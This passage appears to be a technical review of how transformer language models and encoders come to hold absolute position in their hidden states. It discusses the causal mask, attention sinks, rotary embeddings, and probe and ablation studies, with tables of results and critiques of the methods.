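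The positional part can spread across many channels. If the positional means drift mainly in one direction, every channel in which that direction has a sizeable component drifts too. That may be why Yu and colleagues usually find dozens or even hundreds of channels with some steady change.

To select one of them, they use a search with four steps:

1. For each channel and layer, fit a cubic polynomial to the average value as a function of position.
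2. Keep the channel if the fitted curve only rises or only falls in more than a quarter of the layers.
3. Rank the remaining channels by smoothness, measured by the squared second derivative added up over all positions, and keep the ten smoothest.
4. Multiply each of these ten by a constant while the model runs, and choose the channel that gives the lowest loss on 100 retrieval problems.

The constant, again chosen for the lowest loss, is usually 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1. The search takes about ten minutes, while testing every channel of a 7-billion-parameter model would take almost three days.

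The first two steps are fairly lenient. A cubic fitted to noise sometimes increases over its whole range, and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so agreement among a quarter of them adds little evidence. The smoothness score also favours channels with small values, because halving a channel's values divides its score by four. The final choice depends on the retrieval loss, so the selected channel is the most useful of the ten but may not be the one that follows position most closely.

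### What changes when a channel is scaled

Yu and colleagues scale the channel only in the middle layers, usually layers 10 to 25 of a 32-layer model. The scaling affects only the attention scores of the last token in the prompt. The model computes that token's query and all the keys from hidden states in which the channel is scaled, and leaves the values unchanged.

The tests covered eight models. Seven use rotary embeddings: two sizes each of Llama-2 and Vicuna (a chat model based on Llama), plus Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. The eighth, MPT-30B, uses ALiBi. In one task, the models had to answer a question from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Average accuracy rose in all eight models, by 1.4 to 9.3 percentage points.

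In the other task, the models had to find the value for a given key in a list of 140 random key-value pairs, about 10,000 tokens long. The table shows accuracy before and after scaling for six of the models. The average is over five locations of the requested pair in the list.

| Model | Pair at the start | In the middle | At the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77.6 → 63.6 | 62.0 → 82.2 | 78.0 → 94.6 | 55.6 → 63.8 |
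| Llama-2-13B | 74.2 → 41.2 | 70.4 → 49.6 | 86.8 → 84.8 | 71.0 → 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.8 → 97.6 | 89.0 → 90.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 | 94.2 → 94.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 98.6 → 97.6 | 62.4 → 97.6 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 82.3 → 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 100.0 → 97.2 | 84.6 → 98.8 | 56.4 → 94.4 | 79.6 → 92.5 |
| MPT-30B | 71.4 → 99.0 | 31.6 → 48.6 | 74.0 → 69.4 | 50.7 → 65.9 |

The headline improvement of 15.2% is the gain in percentage points for Gemma-7B and MPT-30B. In Gemma, almost all of the gain comes from the middle of the list, as expected if the scaling corrects a positional bias. In MPT, accuracy rose by 28 points at the start of the list and only 17 in the middle, so correcting that bias cannot be the whole explanation. Llama-2-13B got much worse, even though the search had selected its channel on the same kind of problem.

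On LongBench, a collection of more realistic long-text tasks, average scores hardly changed. Newer models such as Qwen2.5 already score almost perfectly on retrieval tasks like these, so the method may help them less.

Two smaller experiments are better evidence than the accuracy scores of whether models use the positional part of their hidden states. In Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from channel 213 at the tokens of a single pair, in layers 15 to 20. Whether or not that pair was the requested one, it then received more attention than the first pair in the list. In Vicuna-7B, they varied the scaling factor from 2 to −2. Factors above 1 shifted attention towards the start of the list, and negative factors shifted it towards the end. Accuracy was highest between 0.5 and −1.

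The gradual shift in Vicuna is good evidence that the channel affects where the model attends. It is less clear that the channel does this because it encodes position. Multiplying a channel by a constant changes all four terms of the mean decomposition in that coordinate. In Llama-2-7B, channel 2,393 has an average value near 2 as well as positional variation, and the chosen factor of −1 reverses the sign of both, along with any content. In a rotary model, reversing the global mean could change the attention pattern by itself.

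One could separate these effects by subtracting only the positional mean in that channel, leaving the global mean and the content unchanged. If the neglect of the middle shrinks by the same amount, the positional part is responsible. Repeating the experiment on channels with similar values but no trend would provide a control.

### A content vector kept apart from rotary keys

Some newer decoders separate position from content in their architecture. Multi-head latent attention, introduced in DeepSeek-V2 in 2024, compresses each hidden state into a short vector. All heads compute their values and one part of their keys from this vector, without rotation. The other part of the key comes directly from the hidden state and carries the rotary encoding. This design is meant to save memory, since the model can store the short vector instead of full keys and values for every head.

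The design doesn't guarantee that the short vector is free of position. A linear map followed by a normalisation produces the vector from the hidden state, which may already contain absolute position from earlier layers. Whether the compression keeps this information depends on training.

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, tested this on a small model of their own, with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and hidden states of 512 coordinates that it compresses to 128. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics and then on simple children's stories. Using 100 passages of 128 tokens, they fitted linear probes to the short vector and to the full hidden state. At layer 12, the probes had these accuracies:

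| Property | Short vector | Full hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Identity of the token | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |

The short vector's position accuracy is 21.7%, about three and a half times the chance level of 6.25%. S and colleagues describe this as near chance and conclude that the vector represents only content. Measured from chance, however, it keeps half of the full hidden state's position accuracy, so the compression weakens position information without removing it. In the other layers they tested, the short vector's accuracy was between 13% and 22%.

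The comparison with content is also not clear-cut. Most words in a story are not characters, so a probe that always outputs "no" could score highly on the first property. Token identity is a stricter test, and the short vector keeps about three quarters of the accuracy on it, a larger share than it keeps for position. But any compression from 512 to 128 coordinates loses something, and comparison with a random projection of the same size would show how much of the loss in each row is specific to training.

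Part of the 21.7% could be content. Children's stories tend to open in similar ways, so if the passages start at the beginning of a story, a probe can predict early positions from the words. All the results come from a single training run of a model about 2,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2.

Even the full hidden state gives only 37.2% accuracy, although the probe just has to place each token in one of 16 ranges of a 128-token passage, not find its exact position. This small rotary decoder evidently encodes position, but a linear probe has much more difficulty recovering it than from GPT-2's stored position vectors.

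### Which of the GPT-2 findings carry over

Low rank is the finding that transfers best. Massive activations could fully explain Llama-2's stable rank of 1.00, but they should affect the ScreeNOT estimate less. They all point in nearly the same direction, so they would account for one or two of the 8 to 11 detected directions. The remaining directions are still very few out of 4,096.

No measurement of a rotary decoder shows a positional direction that dominates the hidden states as one does in GPT-2. The measured ratios of 0.06 to 0.23 are unreliable, however, because spikes may dominate both matrices used to compute them. Removing the spikes would shrink both singular values, so the ratios could rise or fall.

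Position and context probably overlap well above chance in Llama-2, so their orthogonality is doubtful. Spikes could cause some of this overlap too. A text with no full stop or line break lacks the second spike, so its context mean differs from the others along v, which would also dominate the positional means. For a spike of 1,000 in a 512-token text, the difference is about 2 in the affected coordinate, ten times the median magnitude of an ordinary value. Recomputing the cosines without the spike tokens would show whether position and context in Llama-2 overlap along any other direction.

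## Where a rotary decoder's positional part comes from

The hidden states at the input of a rotary decoder contain only token vectors, and the rotation makes each attention score depend on the offset between two tokens. Yet some coordinates in Llama-2-7B drift steadily over 1,000 tokens of random text. The drift must start with the causal mask, the only other part of the architecture that treats positions differently. Because of the mask, later tokens average over more tokens than earlier ones, and the first token can attend only to itself.

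### More terms in the softmax

Suppose a head's scores depend only on the offset, so that the token at position t scores the token at position s with f(t − s). Ruscio and colleagues point out that the attention weight still depends on t:

a_t,s = exp(f(t − s)) / Z_t, with Z_t = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(t − 1))

The numerator of an attention weight depends on position only through the offset between the two tokens, but the denominator at position t is a sum of t terms. If all scores are equal, the token three places back gets a weight of 1/5 at position 5 and 1/1,000 at position 1,000.

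How long this effect lasts depends on f. In ALiBi's steepest head, which subtracts 1/2 per token, Z_t is within 1% of its limit by position 10, and the weights hardly depend on absolute position after that. In the shallowest head, this takes more than 1,000 tokens. With rotary encoding and a fixed query and key, f is a sum of cosines, so it can't fall below a certain value. Z_t therefore never converges, although each new term changes it by a shrinking proportion.

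This is not enough to create a positional mean. In the first layer of a rotary model reading randomly cut text, the average value vector v̄ is the same at every position. If the weights don't depend on the text, the average output at position t is

Σ_s a_t,s v̄ = v̄

because the weights sum to one. Dong and colleagues make this point for uniform attention, and it holds for any fixed pattern of weights. To leave a trace in the average, a head needs weights that depend on content, or a token whose value differs from the average.

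Dong and colleagues construct an example of content-dependent weights. One coordinate of the token vectors follows a standard normal distribution, and the head uses it as both the score and the value of a token, so tokens with larger values get more weight. At position 1 there is only one token, and the average output is 0. At position 2 the larger of two values gets more weight, and the average rises to about 0.36. At later positions t it approaches 1 − 2.7/t, which is 0.97 at position 100 and 0.997 at position 1,000. The average therefore separates the first few positions clearly but barely separates later ones. A slowly rotating pair of coordinates gives almost the same result, since a rotation of 1/10,000 radian per token reduces the score by only 2% over 2,048 tokens.

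### The first token as a fixed reference

The first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, whatever its score. Its hidden state in the next layer is therefore a function of its current hidden state alone:

h_1^(ℓ+1) = F_ℓ(h_1^(ℓ))

where F_ℓ stands for the whole layer. By induction, its own embedding determines its state at every depth. If each text starts with the same beginning-of-text marker, that state is the same in every text. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this with eight prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the first token's hidden state did not vary between prompts at any layer they checked. In the middle layers it was about 14 times as long as a typical hidden state.

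Later tokens mix in this constant vector. If v_1 is the first token's value and a_t is the weight it receives from position t, the average output is

v̄ + a_t (v_1 − v̄)

as long as the other weights don't depend on content. The output moves along a straight line as a_t changes, and a_t changes with t because of the growing denominator. Together, the two effects of the mask produce a positional mean.

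*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) contains a worked example for a model without positional encoding. One coordinate is 1 for the marker and 0 for every other token. A head with identical keys attends uniformly and copies this coordinate, so its output at position t is 1/t. The feed-forward block then converts 1/t into t. This last step relies on the theorem that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes that reliance as a practical limitation. The objection is reasonable, because 1/t differs by only about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001, and the network would have to magnify that about a million times to turn it into a difference of 1.

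Some models, including Qwen-2.5, have no start marker, so their first hidden state varies with the text. Its average over texts can still differ sharply from v̄, because almost any word develops massive activations when it comes first.

### From the first few positions to all of them

Dong and colleagues studied how the positional part builds up in six variants of TinyLlama. They took an existing checkpoint, changed its positional encoding or its attention, and trained each variant on another 50 billion tokens in texts of 2,048 tokens. Three variants use full causal attention, with rotary encoding, ALiBi or no positional encoding. The other three restrict each token's attention to a window of recent tokens. Two of these have no positional encoding and use windows of 512 and 80 tokens, and the third has rotary encoding and a window of 512. Because TinyLlama uses rotary encoding, the variants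 without it started from weights trained with it, so the researchers also trained a model without positional encoding from scratch.

In PCA plots of the positional vectors (the plain averages at each position), only about the first four tokens are distinct after the first layer, and the others lie close together. By layer 7, the vectors are spread evenly over all positions. The first-layer plots of Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B show the same few distinct tokens. Later tokens may already differ slightly after the first layer without the plots showing it, since a few outliers can make the other points look like a single cluster.

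The windowed variants show where the later differences come from. With a window of 512, a token at position 1,000 can't receive anything from the start of the text in one layer. Tokens out of reach of the start must all have the same positional vector, because their surroundings are the same on average. Dong and colleagues used such a vector as a reference and called a position distinct if its vector's cosine similarity with the reference was below 0.99. After the first layer only the initial tokens were distinct, and each further layer added about 512 positions, which is the fastest rate at which information from the start can travel through the windows.

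Repeated averaging explains how a difference of 1/t can become large in a model with full attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyse networks that consist only of causal attention. With uniform weights, the third token takes a third of its first-layer output from the first token. In the second layer, it averages three vectors that contain the first token in shares of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the share rises to 61%. The same calculation for later positions gives these shares:

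| Layers of uniform attention | Position 500 | Position 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 50% | 40% |

The two positions are almost indistinguishable after one layer but differ by ten percentage points after seven. Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% at every position as the number of layers grows, so the differences would disappear again in a very deep network of this kind. Real transformers mix more slowly because the residual connection preserves each token's own vector.

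### Why deleting part of a vector does more damage

If later tokens get their positional information from the first ones, disturbing the first ones should disturb the whole curve. Dong and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the value vectors of selected tokens in every head after the first layer. They measured perplexity, and the cosine similarity between the old and new positional vectors of all tokens after position 256.

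The first few tokens have a special role in the rotary variant. Deleting the positional means of the first four tokens raised perplexity above 1,000 and lowered the similarity to 0.17. Deleting those of tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99 and perplexity almost unchanged.

Deleting the entire positional vector, including the global mean, did much less damage in the rotary models. The table shows perplexity after deletions at roughly the first four tokens.

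| Model | Unchanged | Whole value deleted | Positional vector deleted | Positional mean deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no encoding | 7.6 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| TinyLlama, rotary | 6.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 | over 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | over 1,000 |
| Yi-9B | 7.1 | 8.0 | 37.9 | over 1,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 217 |

The formula v̄ + a_t (v_1 − v̄) suggests why. Deleting the positional mean turns the first token's value into the global mean, so v_1 = v̄, the second term vanishes, and the average output is the same at every position. Deleting the whole positional vector sets v_1 to about zero. The output is then (1 − a_t) v̄, which still varies with position because the first token still differs from the rest. Consistent with this, the positional vectors of later tokens in the rotary variant kept a similarity of 0.85 when the whole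 positional vector was deleted, compared with 0.17 when only the positional mean was.

Attention sinks make the difference larger. Their values are usually small, so a head can put most of its weight on the sink and add little to the hidden state. Setting these values to zero therefore changes little, but replacing them with an average value makes every such head add a large vector at every position. If the sink gets 60% of the weight and has a value near zero, the average part of the output grows 2.5 times, from 0.4v̄ to v̄. In the variant without encoding, deleting the values alone is already disastrous, as expected if its first tokens carry a positional signal that the model can't get elsewhere.

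The perplexity of over 1,000 in the rotary models is weak evidence that they need the positional curve, because deleting the positional mean removes the curve and also shifts the average output of many heads. A better experiment would delete the positional mean, then add a constant vector to each head's output to restore its original average over all positions. If perplexity recovered, the shift would have caused most of the damage.

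Llama-3-8B also depends on the non-positional part of its first tokens. Deleting that part raised perplexity to 17.6, about as much as deleting the tokens' positional vectors did. The same deletion hardly affected the rotary TinyLlama variant, whose perplexity rose only to 6.6.

### Sinks, decay with distance and longer texts

Dong and colleagues also removed the positional vectors or positional means from the queries and keys, leaving the values unchanged. They plotted attention over the first 100 tokens for one head in the fifth layer, and report similar patterns in many others. Attention to the first tokens dropped sharply in the variants with rotary encoding and without positional encoding. Attention also stopped declining with distance in the variant without positional encoding, and became flatter in the rotary variant. In Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, the high attention to the first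 tokens disappeared too, but attention still declined with distance, which the rotation can produce by itself.

Dong and colleagues conclude that sinks probably come from the positional information in the first tokens. But when a marker always comes first, its effect can't be distinguished from that of its position, and the averages attribute both to position 1. Ruscio and colleagues separated the two by moving the marker to the ninth position. In Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, a strong sink moved with it. When they replaced the marker in Llama with a random uncommon word, the sink at the first position nearly vanished. This is hard to reconcile with the massive activations that almost any word develops there, but it shows that at least part of the "positional" vector at position 1 comes from the marker.

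On texts longer than those in training, the positional vectors leave their usual range. Llama-3-8B was trained on lengths of up to 8,192 tokens. At twice that length, its perplexity was over 1,000, and its positional vectors had a similarity of only 0.30 with those inside the limit. Attention on the initial tokens fell from 0.47 within the limit to 0.005 near the end. In a rotary model, unfamiliar rotation angles could directly cause the high perplexity and the drop in attention, and the positional vectors could change only as a result.

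TinyLlama without positional encoding also fails beyond 2,048 tokens, but it has no rotations, so Dong and colleagues could change the positional vectors alone. At layer 4, they replaced the positional vectors of all but the first four tokens with a stretched version of the normal curve, so that position 4,000 received roughly the vector of position 2,000, made 10% longer. On books of 4,096 tokens, perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 15.6, compared with 11.9 at the trained length. This is the study's best evidence that a model uses its positional vectors, because random damage would not improve predictions.

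A common method for extending rotary models slows the rotations when the text is longer than usual. This has a similar effect without directly editing the hidden states. In the rotary variant at 4,096 tokens, it kept perplexity at 6.0 and stretched the curve of positional vectors by a factor of 2.05, with a similarity of 0.99 to the original vectors. So the absolute position in a rotary model's hidden states depends on the rotation speeds, even though the rotation encodes only offsets.

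### Measuring leakage in the scores

Ruscio and colleagues approach the problem from the attention scores. For each head, they predict the score from the offset alone, with a separate free parameter for every offset. They then add the positions of the query and the key to the regression. The increase in R² is what they call leakage:

ΔR² = R²(offset and positions) − R²(offset only)

A separate parameter for each offset matters because a straight line could not follow the cosines of a rotary score, and the measure would count the mismatch as absolute position. One of the two added positions is redundant, since the query's position is the key's position plus the offset. The measure therefore detects only a straight-line trend along the text and would miss a positional effect that rises and then falls by the same amount.

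On 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the leakage averaged 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, so absolute position explained between 1% and 2% of the variation in scores. Single heads in Mistral reached 0.24. In Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave about the same average as ordinary text, which rules out a gradual change in content as the cause.

When the researchers removed the causal mask from the trained models, 35% of the leakage survived in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. They attribute the surviving part to position in the residual stream and the rest to the softmax denominator. By position of the query, the leakage was as follows:

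| Query position | 1–5 | 6–12 | 13–25 | 26–50 | 51–100 | 101–200 | 201–256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with mask | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Llama, no mask | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Qwen, with mask | 0.254 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Qwen, no mask | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

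Nearly all of the leakage is in the first 25 positions. To find its source, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the marker's embedding in Llama with that of a random vocabulary item, again without the mask. This reduced the leakage at the first five positions by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. Replacing the first token's hidden state at one middle layer with an average from the middle of the text reduced it by 22%. Making the same replacement at every layer raised it by 28%, which they attribute to the variation this introduces between prompts.

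The leakage doesn't have a single location. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts position reduced the leakage by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the attention sink reduced it by 8%, compared with 17% for switching off 52 random heads.

### Does the leakage split into two parts?

The division between mask and residual stream assumes that the two contributions add up:

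leakage with mask = mask component + residual-stream component

and that the second component stays the same when the mask is gone. Ruscio and colleagues state this openly as an approximation. It is a strong one. Without the mask, the first token attends to the whole text, so its own embedding no longer determines its state. The ablation thus destroys the mechanism to which the researchers trace part of the residual-stream component. The 40% reduction shows that the identity of the opening token matters in an unmasked Llama, but the effect in a normal Llama could be larger or smaller.

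There is a similar reason for doubt in the table, where Llama's leakage between positions 6 and 50 is slightly higher without the mask than with it. The differences are within the margin of error, but taken at face value they would make the mask's share negative.

It is also unclear how the denominator Z_t can contribute to this measure, because the paper defines leakage on the scores before the softmax and Z_t enters only afterwards. The mask can affect the scores indirectly, through earlier layers' effect on the hidden states, but that effect would belong to the residual stream. The first layer has no earlier layers, so removing the mask should leave its scores unchanged. Yet the leakage in Mistral's first layer falls by about half, which would make sense if the measurements used the attention weights instead.

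Finally, the shares are inconsistent. Without the mask, between 50% and 90% of Mistral's leakage remains in each layer, but only 12% remains in the whole model. An overall share can't be lower than the share in every layer, so the two calculations must use different data, perhaps different query positions. The total leakage and its dependence on the mask are better established than the exact shares.

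### What a causal mask can and cannot encode

The mask can also make scores depend on position when all positional means are zero. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a transformer without learned weights, positional encoding or feed-forward blocks, whose input vectors have length one and are orthogonal on average. Attention adds to each vector the average of all vectors up to and including itself. This gives the first vector a length of 2 and later ones a length near 1. Later vectors are also shorter in the random-weight model of Chi and colleagues. Before normalisation, a query has the same expected inner product with every earlier key. Normalisation divides by length, so the shorter, more recent keys get higher scores. For a query at position 50, the second-layer score is 0.034 for the key just before it and 0.018 for the first key.

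The effect is small, and trained models may not rely on it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* reports that in the later layers of small trained models, the vectors no longer get steadily shorter along the text, and in the last layer of one model the order was reversed.

Wu and colleagues tested what a network can learn from the mask in practice. Their small networks read eight item-label pairs and then gave the label of a final item, whose class matched one of the eight. In training, the matching pair was always the first or the last. Two-layer networks with rotary encoding or fixed sines and cosines learned to favour both ends. Those with only a causal mask learned to favour the first pair but not the last. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask only creates a preference for the start and does not replace positional encoding.

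This suggests that networks don't easily find a solution like the construction that computes 1/t and then t. It doesn't refute the construction, because the networks studied have no feed-forward block between the attention layers and no marker at the start. The result also suggests that in a rotary decoder, the rotation identifies nearby tokens by their offset, while the mask supplies a rough distance from the start.

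In a single layer, ALiBi and slow rotations favour recent tokens, but over many layers the mask counteracts this by favouring early ones. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues calculate that after L layers a token's influence is greatest at a distance of about L/(e^m − 1), where m is the slope. With 24 layers, that is 37 tokens for the steepest slope of 1/2 and about 6,100 for the shallowest of 1/256. They find a similar trade-off for rotary encoding, but with a much weaker bias towards recent tokens.

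### An early signal and a curve at position 1,000

The two studies measure different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between leakage concentrated in the first 25 tokens and positional vectors that are distinct over 2,048 tokens. Leakage is a share of the variation in individual scores, and most of that variation comes from content. A positional vector is an average over 32,000 texts, which reduces the content's contribution by a factor of about 180. A signal that explains 0.3% of the variation in individual scores can still give a clear curve after such averaging, and a PCA plot doesn't show how small the signal is.

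The leakage measure also gives more weight to early queries if the first token is a sink. The sink is one of four keys for a query at position 4 but one of 250 at position 250, where it accounts for much less of the variation in scores. This may partly explain the decline in the table.

The effect persists in longer texts. Kim and colleagues averaged the attention scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B over 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and subtracted the average for each offset. After the first layer, a pattern of about ±1 remained, compared with scores of about ±10. Squaring that ratio gives roughly 1% of the variance, close to the leakage in the shorter texts. The pattern was strongest at the first few keys.

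Sinks can also extend the positional signal far into a text. Suppose the first token's score exceeds all the others, which are equal, by a fixed lead. Its weight at position t is then e^lead / (e^lead + t − 1):

| Lead of the first token | Position 10 | Position 100 | Position 500 | Position 1,000 | Position 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 7 | 99% | 92% | 69% | 52% | 35% |

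If the first token's attention score has a lead of 7 over the others, its attention weight falls gradually over the whole text, whereas with no lead almost all the change happens in the first few dozen positions. The amount of the first token's vector that the head adds falls with the weight. Some GPT-2 heads encode position this way, by varying their attention to the opening marker. In a rotary model the lead would also vary with distance and content, but almost every head of Llama 3 8B has a strong attention sink.

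An effect from the first token can therefore support a positional curve at position 1,000, but only a coarse one. Even with a lead of 7, the weights at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by 0.00025. The probes in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* show the same loss of precision in a model without positional encodings. They predict position accurately near the start and less precisely further on.

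It remains unclear whether sinks account for the curve this far into the text in a rotary model. Ruscio and colleagues used texts of at most 768 tokens. Dong and colleagues plotted attention to the first token by position only for the variant without positional encoding, and for Llama-3-8B they give a single average over the trained length. One could test this by holding the attention weight on the first token constant across positions in every head, rescaling the other weights to match, and recomputing the positional means. If the curve flattened beyond position 100, the varying weight on the sink would be its main source there.

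## Models without a causal mask: text encoders and vision transformers

In a rotary decoder, the causal mask and the rotation act together, so it is hard to tell what the rotation contributes by itself. Text encoders such as BERT and most image models have no causal mask, so every token attends to every other token. In a rotary encoder, any information about absolute position in the hidden states must therefore come from the rotation combined with either the edges of the input or special tokens at fixed places.

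### What the edges of the input can supply

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, prove a limit on such models. As in the argument about a text of one repeated token, identical input tokens give identical outputs at every position, however deep the network is. This holds for any way of computing the attention scores, including rotation, as long as the attention weights sum to one. Such a network therefore can't mark the first token in every possible input.

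Encoders may recover more position information when the tokens vary. Luo and colleagues tested whether three-layer encoders could output the position of every token in random sequences of 128 tokens. Accuracy stayed below 60% with a learned bias for each offset, as in Google's T5 model. It reached 100% when they also multiplied the attention weights by a learned factor for each offset, so that the weights no longer had to sum to one. For example, if all the weights are 1/128, a factor of 1 for the current and earlier tokens and 0 for later ones makes the weights at position t add up to t/128, which identifies the position.

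Ruscio and colleagues treat the softmax denominator as a source of positional information only under a causal mask, because without one it has the same number of terms everywhere. But the terms still differ near the edges of the text. Suppose each score falls by 1/2 per token of distance in both directions. A token in the middle of a long text then puts 24% of its attention on itself, while the first token, which has neighbours on only one side, puts 39% on itself. Ten tokens into the text, the denominator is already within 1% of its value in the middle. As in a decoder, this difference in the denominator affects the average output only if the weights also depend on content, or if some token has an unusual value, such as the marker that opens most encoder inputs.

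### A text encoder with a separate position stream

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski tested what encoders do with position in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. They built an encoder whose hidden states have 48 coordinates for position and 720 for meaning. They chose such a small position stream because of Song and Zhong's finding that the positional part has few dimensions. A learned position vector enters the small stream and the token's vector enters the large one. The attention score is

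score = semantic match + positional match + bias for the offset

where each match is an inner product of a query and a key from the same stream. The design leaves out the two cross terms between position and content. Both streams use the same attention weights, but their values stay separate. The feed-forward block reads the two streams together and writes to each of them, so it is the only place where they mix directly. The final step, which guesses masked-out words, reads only the semantic stream.

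For comparison, Lequeu and colleagues trained three ordinary encoders with 720 coordinates: one with rotary embeddings, one with learned absolute position vectors, and one with a learned bias for each offset. Like the split model, each has six layers of six heads and saw about 22 billion tokens of web text, in inputs of at most 512 tokens. During training, the researchers shifted the position numbers by a random amount, so that a short text could start at position 80 or 200. The separation did little harm on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, where the split model averaged 0.78 and the rotary and absolute models averaged 0.79.

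### Two slow waves or many fast ones

Two principal components account for 94.1% of the variance of the learned position vectors in the split model, but only 23.4% in the ordinary encoder with absolute position vectors. Random vectors would give about 7% in the split model's 48 dimensions and 1% in the ordinary encoder's 720. Both sets of learned vectors are therefore far more concentrated than chance, and the difference in dimension explains little of the gap between them.

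The components also differ in how quickly they vary along the text. The four slowest waves make up more than 98% of each of the first two components in the split model, but less than 0.2% in the ordinary encoder. They would make up 0.8% of white noise, so the ordinary encoder's leading components oscillate quickly along the text.

This seems at first to conflict with the smooth, low-dimensional curve of GPT-2's stored position vectors. GPT-2 and the ordinary encoder both learn one vector per position, so learning positions this way does not guarantee a smooth curve. The masked-word task does not prevent one either, since the split model is trained on the same task.

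A more likely explanation is that the position vectors serve different purposes in the two models. In the split model, the bias already gives a head the distance and direction between two tokens, so the position vectors need to give only a rough location. In the ordinary encoder, only the vectors can distinguish a token's left neighbour from its right one, so they need components that change from one token to the next. GPT-2 also lacks such a bias, but its mask prevents a token from attending to its right neighbour. The random shifts may also contribute, because they make differences between positions more useful than the position numbers. The comparison does not include an ordinary encoder with both absolute vectors and an offset bias, which would show whether the slow waves come from the bias or from the separation.

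These figures also describe only the stored vectors. The positional means in later layers, which Song and Zhong measured, could be smoother.

### A position stream that follows sentences

Two components hold about 90% of the position stream's variance throughout the network. But the stream holds more than the position number. In PCA plots, tokens from the same sentence form clusters, which move further apart with each layer. When Lequeu and colleagues gave each stream its own feed-forward block, the clusters did not form, so the model seems to need direct access to the words to find sentence boundaries.

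Sentences end at different places in different texts, so averaging over texts would remove most of this clustering, and the mean decomposition would assign it to the non-positional part. The 48 coordinates therefore contain more than the positional means. The 94.1% applies only to the stored vectors, not to everything the stream later holds.

The researchers tested what each head relies on by removing one of the three terms of the score at a time and measuring how much the attention weights changed. Nine of the 36 heads specialise in matching content. The others depend strongly on the position stream, and none depends mainly on the offset bias. In some content-matching heads, the bias mostly stops tokens from attending to themselves.

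### What probes recover from each encoder

The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict a token's position in 512-token documents made from Wikipedia articles, using 400 documents for fitting and 100 for testing. The table shows R² by layer.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Offset bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
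| Absolute vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Split model, position stream | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | – |
| Split model, semantic stream | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

An R² of 0.32 corresponds to a typical error of about 120 tokens, compared with 148 for always guessing the middle of the text and 15 for an R² of 0.99. A linear probe can therefore recover some absolute position from the rotary encoder, but not much. This information could come from the edges of the text or the start and end markers. It could also come from content, since the documents are ordinary text and there was no test on random tokens. A linear probe would miss a signal that is equally strong at both ends of the text, such as the distance to the nearest edge.

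The split is incomplete because position enters the semantic stream through both the shared attention weights and the shared feed-forward block. After one layer, that stream already gives an R² of 0.44, which is more than the rotary encoder reaches at any depth.

To find out why the model with absolute vectors loses so much position information in its last layer, Lequeu and colleagues retrained the split model with a final step that predicts words from both streams. Up to layer 4, the probes gave similar results for both versions. In the last layer, R² for the position stream fell sharply only in the version that used that stream to predict words. GPT-2's positional part also shrinks near the output. The retraining experiment is the most direct evidence that word prediction can cause such a loss.

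The control has a weakness. In the original split model, nothing after the last layer reads the position stream, so training never adjusts what that layer writes there, and the residual connection can pass the position through. The experiment shows that prediction removes position, but not that a layer with a different function would keep it.

### Position within a sentence

Another probe predicted how far through its sentence a token is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the final punctuation mark. Its R² was between 0.63 and 0.80 in layers 1 to 4 of all three ordinary encoders. In the split model, the semantic stream reached 0.76 and the position stream never exceeded 0.06. Progress through a sentence is therefore almost entirely part of the content, as it is in the mean decomposition. The text contains many clues to it, such as a nearby full stop.

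A third probe, for a sentence's number in the document, gave nearly the same values as the probe for token position. This provides little evidence about document structure, because sentence number and token position increase almost together.

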